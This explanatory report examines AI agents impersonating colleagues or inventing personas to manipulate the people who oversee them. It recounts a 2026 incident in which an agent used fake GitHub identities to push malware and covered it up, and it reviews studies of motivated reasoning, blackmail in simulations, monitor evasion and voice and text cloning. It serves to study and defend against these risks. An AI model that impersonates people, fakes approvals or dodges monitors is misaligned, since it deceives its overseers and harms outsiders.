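# AI systems that impersonate trusted people to manipulate their own operators

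## What does it mean for an AI to impersonate someone its operators trust?

Impersonation means posing as a particular real person, or as the holder of a role, to someone who trusts that person or role. It is an old method of fraud that criminals now carry out with AI tools. A newer concern is that an AI system might impersonate someone on its own initiative. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) internally to write code and run experiments. An engineer grants these agents access to a system, a reviewer approves their code, and a manager can have them switched off. An agent pursuing something these people had not granted could look for a technical way around them, or it could send one of them a message that seems to come from a colleague, a manager or a relative.

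An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs an AI system and can change its permissions, instructions or training. An *overseer* is a person whose job includes reviewing, approving or stopping what the system does. An engineer at an AI company may well be both.

No public study has tested how often a model could manipulate an AI company's staff by impersonating their colleagues. The available evidence comes from related areas: fraud against ordinary companies, experiments on imitation and obedience, trials of staff training, and records of AI systems misbehaving. Any conclusions drawn from it about the people who oversee AI are inferences.

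### Three forms

Suppose an agent lacks write access to a shared computing cluster, and one engineer can grant it. The agent could impersonate a real person. It might write to the engineer under the research lead's name, or call using a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person). It might also use a deepfake (synthetic video, images or audio showing a real person doing or saying something they did not). The agent could instead invent a persona, such as a fictitious new member of the infrastructure team. Or it could write under its own name and falsely claim that the research lead has approved the change.

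An AI that impersonates a real person exploits the trust the engineer already has in that person. This makes the impersonation powerful, but the real person can deny having written the messages. An invented persona has no history with the engineer and can borrow only the standing of the role it claims. Strictly speaking, this is impersonation only if the engineer trusts that role, though using made-up strangers merely to add pressure is closely related. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that used such invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

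Falsely claiming that a trusted person gave an instruction takes the least effort of the three, since it requires only one untrue sentence and no forgery. It may also be the easiest to miss, because agents in an office routinely pass messages between people. An engineer might read "the research lead has approved this" several times a week, usually with good reason to believe it.

People who study online influence campaigns already distinguish impersonating someone from inventing a persona. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0143*, an entry in a catalogue of methods used in such campaigns, lists impersonated and fabricated personas separately, alongside authentic and parody ones. A false claim that someone gave an instruction falls outside that scheme, because the speaker does not pretend to be anyone else.

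None of the three requires a long relationship with the target. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contrasts manipulation through friendship, which takes time to build, with deceptions that only require playing a social identity convincingly for a moment. These deceptions rely on the habits people use to recognize each other, such as trusting a familiar voice. An operator can grant access to a cluster in a couple of minutes, so a brief impersonation may be enough.

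Some imitation is permitted. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) examines "manager clone agents", which simulate a real manager's style to handle tasks and communication on the manager's behalf. Staff who know they are talking to the clone are not being deceived. It becomes a problem when they believe the manager wrote the message personally, or when the clone issues an instruction the manager never authorised it to give. The clone would not need to forge anything, because it could already write in the manager's style from the manager's account, and only the content of the message would be unauthorised.

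### Where impersonation sits among forms of manipulation

Security specialists class impersonation as *social engineering*, which means getting access or approval by deceiving people instead of breaking into systems. *Social Engineering* (2026), part of a widely used catalogue of attack methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers who pose as an executive, a colleague or a supplier to get the target to act for them. Impersonation overlaps with two common crimes. *Spear phishing* is a deceptive message written for one particular recipient, and *business email compromise* is fraud in which a message seems to come from an executive, colleague or supplier and asks for money or data.

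Impersonation can be confused with *spoofing*, which *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses to mean gaining access with someone else's credentials and so interacting with a system under a false identity. The paper considers an AI agent that obtains an overseer's login and then acts as that overseer, which bypasses human oversight completely. In that case the agent deceives a computer, whereas in impersonation as defined here it deceives a person, who then uses their own valid login to do what the agent asked. The two can also combine, as when an agent takes over a manager's account to write to an engineer.

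The fullest account of how an AI might manipulate its own developers comes from Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. By a misaligned system they mean one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. They divide manipulation into three types:

- *Incentivisation* changes what the target stands to gain or lose. A bribe is inducement, and a threat is coercion.
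- *Persuasion* changes the target's beliefs or values through argument and rhetoric. It is rational if it offers reasons that at least look valid, and non-rational if it works on social, emotional or cognitive biases.
- *Deception* leads the target to a false belief that produces the desired behaviour. Explicit deception uses false statements, while implicit deception leaves out facts that point the other way.

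An appendix sorts 38 techniques into these types, roughly from simple to complex. "Sophisticated Impersonation Attempts" is fourth from the end, listed under explicit deception and described as "Adopting another's identity through advanced spoofing techniques." That placement fits a live deepfake of a manager much better than a false claim that someone gave an instruction, which requires no spoofing and is closer to what the appendix calls a basic authority appeal. Most real attempts would also mix types, as Dassanayake and colleagues expect of manipulation in general. A forged message from a boss is explicit deception about who wrote it, but much of its effect comes from deference and urgency, which belong under non-rational persuasion.

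Their case for taking the risk seriously has three steps. A misaligned model inside a company would probably try to manipulate employees, because it talks to them all day and they can grant most of what would serve its goals, such as fewer restrictions and more access. Without special defences, it would probably succeed, because models already persuade about as well as people do, do not tire, and can use the competitive pressure on firms to justify haste. Success could be very harmful, especially if someone helped the model copy its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company's control.

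The second step is the weakest for impersonation, because much of its evidence measures persuasion, such as winning debates or talking people out of conspiracy theories. A model can be very persuasive and still fail to pass for a particular colleague, and a model that passes easily may never need to argue. Dassanayake and colleagues also judged in July 2025 that then-current models were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks, but that judgement is now dated.

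### Who would receive the message

Ditz and colleagues place the people who oversee an AI system above the system and below the organisation's management. Overseers watch what the system does and can correct or stop it. They take instructions from management and receive guidelines from outside advisory boards. If an AI system forged an instruction from a manager, the overseer would therefore receive it the same way as genuine orders, and the system would be using the authority of someone two levels above it.

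Engineers who grant access are the obvious targets. An impersonator could ask them to widen an agent's permissions, issue it a credential or connect it to the internet. Reviewers decide whether a code change or an experiment goes ahead, and an impersonator could falsely tell them that a senior colleague has already checked it. MITRE's *Impersonation*, the version of the definition written for AI systems, mentions places where such changes end up, including the repositories that store models and software.

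Security staff can reset a login or dismiss an alert. Criminals already exploit this. MITRE records that the group LAPSUS$ called victims' help desks and posed as legitimate users to get into privileged accounts. Managers can waive a review or approve an exception, which makes them targets, and they are also the most useful people to impersonate. Outside evaluators, who test models before and after release, could be targeted too. An AI posing as their contact at the company could ask them to change the conditions of a test, or to hold back a finding until the company had looked at it. Evaluators may find such a request harder to check because they know fewer of the company's staff by voice and can't ask them in person.

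### An AI inside the organisation and a fraudster outside it

MITRE notes that outside fraudsters typically prepare for impersonation by gathering information about the victims and their organisation, and by acquiring things like email domains to support the false identity. An AI agent working inside a company may already have much of what they need. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes such agents as working autonomously and with broad permissions on the research that will produce their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal workplace chat (Slack) channels, internal documents and the company's codebase, so that it could check whether the draft of a risk report published in August 2026 was candid. That task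 was legitimate, but an agent with the same access could learn how a research lead writes, who reports to whom, and which deadline everyone is worried about. It also has a real company account, so its messages don't come from a suspicious address.

An agent is easier to monitor and restrict than a human fraudster because it runs on computers that its target's employer controls. The employer can record every message the agent sends, limit which tools it can use, and search the records afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announces that Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Companies may also be able to read an agent's planning, whereas a human fraudster can keep plans private. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary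 language to do hard tasks, which makes monitoring that reasoning likely to work.

How much this helps depends on how well the monitoring works. METR found that company monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. METR also found that the agents of early 2026 were much weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries than at engineering. An AI needs the first two skills to impersonate someone well, but it needs little of either to send a short, dull request for access in someone else's name.

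So the inside agent is better informed than most fraudsters, but it is also much easier to watch. The company benefits from this only if a person or program monitors the channel the agent uses.

### The permission request

A simple invented case shows where the difficulty lies.

1. Late on a Friday, an engineer who manages access to a computing cluster receives a chat message. It carries the name and photograph of the research lead on a project that the engineer supports.
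2. The message asks for the project's AI agent to have write access to a shared storage area until Monday, so that a set of experiments does not stall over the weekend. It mentions a job that failed that morning.
3. The engineer remembers the failed job and has granted similar requests before.
4. The engineer makes the change, replies "done" and goes home.

The engineer sees a familiar name, a sensible reason and a small request. The engineer then has to assume that the account belongs to the research lead, that the lead typed the message, that the lead has the authority to approve the request, and that the lead has considered what else the agent could do with the access. The detail about the failed job is probably the most convincing part, because it seems like something only a colleague would know. But the agent was running that job, and shared knowledge is poor proof of identity when the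 possible impostor works on the same project.

The engineer could look closely at the account or ask for the record of which program posted the message, but it would be better to call the research lead on the number in the staff directory. This is a *separate-channel check*, which means confirming a request by a route the requester did not choose and does not control. MITRE recommends a similar check, by telephone or in person. Asking "is this really you?" in the same chat does not count, because whoever controls the account will answer.

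The company could also make its security depend less on the engineer. A *phishing-resistant login* uses a cryptographic key that does not work on a false site, and it involves no code that could be read out to someone else. This would make the lead's account harder to steal, but it would not stop an agent from writing under its own name and misreporting what the lead said. *Dual approval* would require two people to approve an action, so a mistake by the engineer alone would not open the storage area.

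### What must hold for the deception to work

The permission request succeeds only if the model attempts the impersonation, the imitation is convincing enough that the engineer does not reject it, the engineer complies, and no check stops or reverses the change before the agent has used it. Later sections cover these four conditions in turn.

Whether someone believes a request is genuine is a less reliable guide to whether they will comply than one might expect. An engineer can be sure that a request is genuine and still refuse because the rules forbid it. Another can feel uneasy and comply anyway because challenging a senior colleague on a Friday evening is awkward. Employers who send *simulated phishing*, harmless messages that test whether staff can be deceived, mostly observe what staff do and learn little about what they believed.

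METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses a similar scheme to assess whether agents inside AI companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It considers means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). For impersonation, it helps to split opportunity in two, separating checks that rely on the engineer's suspicion from those that don't, because the engineer is both a safeguard and the target. If the engineer is fooled, the first kind of check fails too, but a second approver who calls the research lead independently may still catch the impersonation.

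Because all four conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. In a made-up example where a model has already sent the message, the imitation passes 90 percent of the time, 30 percent of the people who believe it comply, and checks miss 20 percent of the resulting changes. The attempt then has about a 5 percent chance of success (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054), and twenty independent attempts would have about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts affect one another, however, so the chance could be lower or higher. One engineer who reports a strange message can put the whole company on guard and get the agent shut down. If nobody reports it, the agent can learn from the refusal and ask someone else.

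## Have AI systems already impersonated people to get their way?

At least one AI model has tried to get its way by impersonating people. AISI's incident report describes an agent that, during testing in July 2026, posed as invented people and pressed a software developer it had no prior connection to into accepting malicious code. No case made public so far appears to show a model impersonating a real colleague to deceive the people who run it.

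Models had lied about themselves before. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested what GPT-4 could get done in the outside world. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it wasn't, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle. OpenAI described the exchange in GPT-4's system card, a document on the model's risks. Researchers had helped GPT-4 with parts of the task, whereas the agent of 2026 worked alone. GPT-4's lie was also much smaller, because it didn't invent a name or history for itself.

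### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing two versions of a *cyber range*, a simulated corporate network that a model has to break into to find hidden data. It ran seven models through the ranges 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about one in five of its total, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Many of the actions did not involve deceiving a person. For example, in four runs Mythos 5 opened tunnels that made attack tools on the test machines reachable from the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

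The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words associated with the fictional network and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that one developer's email address seemed to confirm the link because it used a domain that the agent had already seen in the records of its test environment. The agent concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install this developer's software, so it could get into the network by putting malicious code in that software.

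The agent created accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. It used the username miraholt31 to offer a bug fix containing hidden malware to myNetwork, a network-scanning program. It also sent five file transfers under made-up names. Two carried malicious files, and it used the other three to urge the *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes go into the program, to accept the fix and release it. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers.

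A bystander noticed that the fix contained malware and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. The agent denied the claim, then replaced the malicious code and said the original was left over from private testing. A second account, in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, joined the discussion to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to the summary of the agent's reasoning that AISI published, the agent had planned for this comment to appear a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would look unconnected. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

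Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. But he had run the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's own Claude chatbot to help confirm what the code did. He stood by his accusation, and the maintainer agreed and closed the proposed change.

AISI discovered the activity separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages according to Gooding.

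### Were any of the identities real?

The identities in the published reports all seem to have been invented. AISI's technical report refers to "fabricated personas" and to a second account posing as another human user. None of the reports mentions the agent borrowing a real person's name or writing style. Human attackers had already used invented contributors in much the same way against the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool.

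Nobody on the project had heard of Lena Brandt, so her only authority came from her role as an outside reviewer with no stake in the argument. Open-source maintainers give weight to such reviews, so this was a weak form of impersonation.

Two smaller episodes more closely resemble the permission request. In the same run, the agent left a message that appeared to come from an automated bot. The message told the next AI agent that the fix had been approved and only needed merging. This is a false claim of approval, the third form of deception described earlier, although its target was a machine. In another run, GitHub suspended an account the agents were using, and Mythos 5 appealed to have it restored while posing as a human. As in the message to the engineer, a model lied about who was asking to people with authority over its access. However, GitHub's staff did not operate the model, and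 the agent did not claim to be anyone they knew.

### Why the attempt failed

The invented people were convincing enough that Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. He told Reuters that he hadn't believed an AI could lie to real developers, and he learned that he had been dealing with one only when AISI contacted him. The attempt failed because the agent was lying about something anyone could check. The code was public, so Demir could run it and see what it did, no matter who had written it or how many people vouched for it.

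An engineer who receives the permission request can't run an equivalent test, because the request contains no code. A safe request would also look the same as a dangerous one. The engineer needs to know whether the research lead sent it, and can't find that out by studying the message. The AISI case is therefore more encouraging for people who review code than for people who grant access.

Even for code, AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Reuters' account supports this. Demir, who was there because he needed something to put on his résumé, raised the alarm before the maintainer rejected the change, and nobody can say what would have happened without him.

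### How much do the test conditions explain?

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools and to make the results reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and behaviour. No monitor watched the runs live, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering. AISI says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

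Some agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one by mistake. According to Gooding, the instructions in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs ruled out the computer that the agent was supposed to attack first. The task therefore looked impossible by legitimate means. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but it doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way with the correct instructions.

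The security writer Bruce Schneier draws a stronger conclusion from the prompt, which AISI published in full. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he argues that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant. A reader's comment under the post quotes a line from the prompt that told the agent to try other methods if its first approach failed.

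The loophole explanation has some merit. AISI had given the agent its goal, and the agent had no stated reason to think that fake identities were off limits. The cover-up doesn't prove that the agent thought it was doing something wrong, since someone taking part in a hacking exercise would also deceive the defenders as part of it. Whether the explanation holds depends on what the agent thought the developers were, and on whether it would have stopped if it had known better.

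### Did the model think the people were simulated?

AISI initially said, in August, that the evidence from the model's reasoning was mixed. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent judged it more likely than not that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it went on to treat the two developers as part of the exercise. These views are compatible, because testers could have planted fictional developers on the real GitHub. If the agent sincerely believed they had, it made an honest mistake about its targets.

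*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up investigation by AISI, tested this directly. When an agent working on a long task has produced more text than it can keep in view, a summary replaces the older material and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet.

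They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 25 samples at each of nine editing levels, from no edits to 16.

With about four of the edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. (The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action against the maintainer as continuing.) They then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

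This is hard to explain as an honest mistake. If a false belief about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. It also counts against the loophole explanation, but less strongly, because a clear prohibition did stop Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples. That suggests AISI could have prevented much of the behaviour with a sentence or two in the prompt. The prohibition was also in a slightly odd place, a summary of past work, when an operator would normally put it in the prompt. Still, it failed in the other 3 samples, and an operator would not be happy with a 12 percent failure rate.

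Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that it reached whatever conclusion made its current plan acceptable instead of following the evidence. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking not. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot or a planted target, though many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it was trying to show.

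The researchers sorted these errors into 15 kinds, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that let them finish. But they had no access to details of the training, and call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

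The approach relies on what a model writes about its own situation, which may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The experiment also starts with an attack already planned, so it measures whether new facts will interrupt a plan, not how often a model would form one.

### Would other models do the same?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them two to five times each. Every challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and named a target that the model was allowed to attack. The researchers tracked how far the model went towards attacking an outsider instead. The stages ranged from looking into the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code, and one intermediate stage was creating a fake identity.

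| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
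| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figures show that the July incident was not a fluke, and that models from two companies will sometimes do the same. They probably understate how readily models invent people, because a model can create a fake identity and then get no further. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 percent. It also ran out of space for text in most of its runs, so both numbers might have been higher in a longer test.

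The last column of the table matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. When Mythos 5 gave up, it was usually for similar reasons. In one run, it wrote that it could not get a working email address or get past the CAPTCHA to open a GitHub account. An agent that already has a company account would not face some of these obstacles, though the two settings are not equivalent.

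### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of its own model. In August it attributed the AISI incident, along with incidents in its own testing, to a failure of operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. In September it published an assessment of its own incidents, in which models had also attacked real systems during security tests, and again named biased reasoning as a recurring problem. That assessment did not cover the July incident and was independent of AISI's investigation, so the agreement between them is some evidence for the diagnosis. On the July incident, the two organisations shared findings as they worked, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an outside review.

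Both organisations found that Anthropic's later models did better. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI's scenarios showed a much steeper fall, from 60 percent to 0.3 percent. The tests differ, but a model that almost never misbehaves in one and does so in nearly a third of runs in the other may still be a risk.

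The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of samples. A model may behave well only because it recognises such a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real change in the model.

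In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate might overstate how often it would behave this way towards real people. But Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real, so AISI recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

### From strangers to operators

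The agent in the July incident never tried to deceive AISI. It worked without human intervention, so it had no engineer to ask for wider access, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's other systems. An agent that lies to a stranger on GitHub might not lie to the people who run it. All of AISI's follow-up experiments also used hacking challenges, where the task is to attack someone, and agents may be more likely to deceive there than in ordinary office work.

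The best-known evidence about AI systems targeting people inside a company comes from simulations. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent that handled a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Blackmail doesn't require impersonation, but in at least one run the agent disguised its message as an automated company alert, which hid the sender but did not impersonate a particular colleague. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this at work. The result does show that models can act against their own operators.

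Dassanayake and colleagues worry about models with goals of their own, but Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task that AISI had set, and it started inventing people when it got stuck. The agent in the permission request is in much the same position. It has experiments to run but lacks the access to run them, so it would have a motive to fake a message from the research lead even without goals of its own.

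Models also seem to suspect that people are simulated outside of tests. OpenAI has reported signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal use, a figure that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. That share is small, but a company's agents may carry out a very large number of tasks. An agent that decides its engineer is fictional could excuse a forged message the same way Mythos 5 excused its attack on the maintainer.

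This kind of reasoning also makes an agent's plans less useful for a company to read. Anthropic found that its offline monitor, which reviews agents' activity afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because it would have accepted the model's written justification. A monitor that looks for admissions of deception may find only the agent's explanation of why the research lead would have said yes.

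## Can people tell an AI imitation from the real person?

People usually can't reliably tell an AI imitation from the real person. In most experiments they do somewhat better than guessing, and in some they do no better. Their accuracy depends on whether they are reading, listening or watching, on how well they know the person, and probably on whether anyone has told them to expect a fake.

A single accuracy figure can mislead because people can make two kinds of error, missing a fake or flagging something genuine. The *hit rate* is the share of fakes that a person flags as fake. The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine messages, voices or videos that they flag as fake. Someone who called everything fake would have a perfect hit rate but would also reject every genuine message from a colleague.

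### Writing

There are two main ways to make a language model imitate a particular writer. The simpler way is to show it a few samples and ask for something new in the same style. The other is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on more of the person's writing, often hundreds or thousands of messages.

AI models given only samples of a person's writing tend to imitate longer, more personal writing poorly. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three product reviews by the same Amazon customer and asked it to review a different kind of product in that customer's style. They did this for 100 customers whose writing styles were unusually consistent, then used software to check whether each new review was close enough in style to have come from the same person.

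Five of the models passed in 0 to 2.5 percent of attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5 percent, but it copied heavily. With the simpler of two prompts, it produced 743 exact matches with sentences in the customers' reviews, while the customers' own reviews had only 58 exact matches with each other. Gupta and Ishihara distinguish such copying from real imitation of style, but an impersonator would have no reason to care about the difference. A message assembled from things the research lead has written might look more authentic to the engineer than a skilful imitation of the lead's style.

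Work email seems much easier to imitate than blog posts. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six older models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of what the new text should say. Software that decides whether two texts share an author accepted about 96 percent of the imitated emails by staff at the energy company Enron, but only about 19 percent of the imitated blog posts. When four of the models wrote from the summary alone, the software still accepted about 85 percent of their emails.

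This is probably because work emails contain little personal style to get wrong. Shared content may also be part of the reason, since the software compared each imitation with the real email behind the summary. But the blog posts shared content with their originals too, and without samples the models passed on only 8 to 10 percent of those.

The samples did make the emails more like the individual's own writing, however. When different software tried to identify the author among 150 Enron employees, its top five guesses included the right name for about 60 percent of the emails written with samples and 28 percent of those written without. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

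Short messages are probably even easier to imitate. People show their style through habits that take some space to appear, such as sentence length, overused words and punctuation. Gupta and Ishihara's software had about 700 words per review to work with. The permission request might be 40 words long, and most of those would depend on its subject, such as the storage area, the deadline and the failed job. A colleague could notice a missing greeting or an odd emoji but would have little else to check. Many people also draft work messages with AI now, so a bland style is weak evidence of forgery.

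### Readers who know the writer

Software did the judging in those studies, and an engineer who has worked with the research lead for years might notice things it misses. For *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues recruited 114 people for three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The participants knew the purpose of the study. The best model working from samples of the person's writing, a version of Claude, passed as the real person in 25 percent of chats. A small Llama model passed in 44 percent after the researchers fine-tuned it on the person's messages and gave it a searchable memory of the person's life. The real people passed in only 71 percent.

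The Llama model was much less capable in general than the models it beat, which suggests that training on real messages mattered more than general ability. About 500 examples were enough to match the best result from samples, and the computing cost less than $5. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT was fine-tuned on much more material, an author's complete works, readers found its text more faithful to the author's style than imitations by expert human writers.

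Few colleagues have written several novels, but many have sent 500 messages. Agents at AI companies also run training experiments as part of their normal work, so they could easily fine-tune a small model. An agent would still need access to the messages, and the training job would probably leave a record.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the judge chats with the real person and an impostor at the same time. The researchers imitated their lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations over more than ten years. Twenty of his friends had up to ten minutes to work out which chat partner was him. They knew one was an impostor, but thought the impostor was another friend. Thirteen chose correctly, which is too few to rule out guessing.

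Even without AI, people weren't much good at telling an imitator from the real person. When groups of friends imitated one another, the judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Judges who chose wrongly were 72 percent confident on average. The rules made the task harder by banning personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the judge had given the other person for a birthday.

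Friends who noticed something odd about the AI often described an exaggerated version of the man they knew. It overused emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" and did not object when one of them called it incompetent. It also did not pick up on a mention of New Orleans, although the man and one of the friends had been to a bachelor party there. An AI making a short request for access would have few chances to make such mistakes.

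Shi and colleagues found that judges did best when they asked about current events or where the other person was, because the models had no access to that information. An agent that can search the web and its company's chat could answer many such questions, and it might have more information about the research lead's morning than the engineer does.

### Voice

Someone listening on the phone has to judge separately whether a voice is synthetic and whether it belongs to the right person. The engineer might notice that a voice sounds slightly mechanical but attribute the flaw to a bad connection and still accept the voice as the research lead's. Or the voice might sound natural but belong to someone else.

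Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, studied the two questions separately. They used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from just two recordings of each. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were AI-generated.

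- When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener said "same" every time.
- When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener said "same" for 83 percent of the pairs.
- When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" for only 11 percent.

The last result shows that listeners could tell similar people apart, so they were not simply saying yes to everything. But they usually accepted a clone as the person it copied.

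In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and mislabeled 33 percent of the real voices as AI-generated. This is better than guessing, but an engineer who answers a call is more likely to wonder whether the caller is the research lead than whether the voice is AI-generated, and clones are very good at being mistaken for the person they copy.

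Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to detect synthetic speech. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, then played the clones and real voices to 50 listeners. The listeners called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices human. In a second experiment with new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent.

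The two studies may have reached different results because the researchers prepared the recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real voices and the clones, while Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in. Six of Barrington and colleagues' clips were classified correctly by every listener, and all six were real voices with mouth clicks and "ums".

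Barrington and colleagues also found that listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. Their clips averaged about five seconds, so a real phone call would give a listener more speech to judge. But both teams used cloning tools from around 2024, and newer tools are probably more convincing. Practice may not help much, since *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgements.

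Four minutes of a senior researcher's speech is often easy to find, because many have given much longer talks or podcast interviews. An agent with access to recorded meetings could use those instead.

### Video

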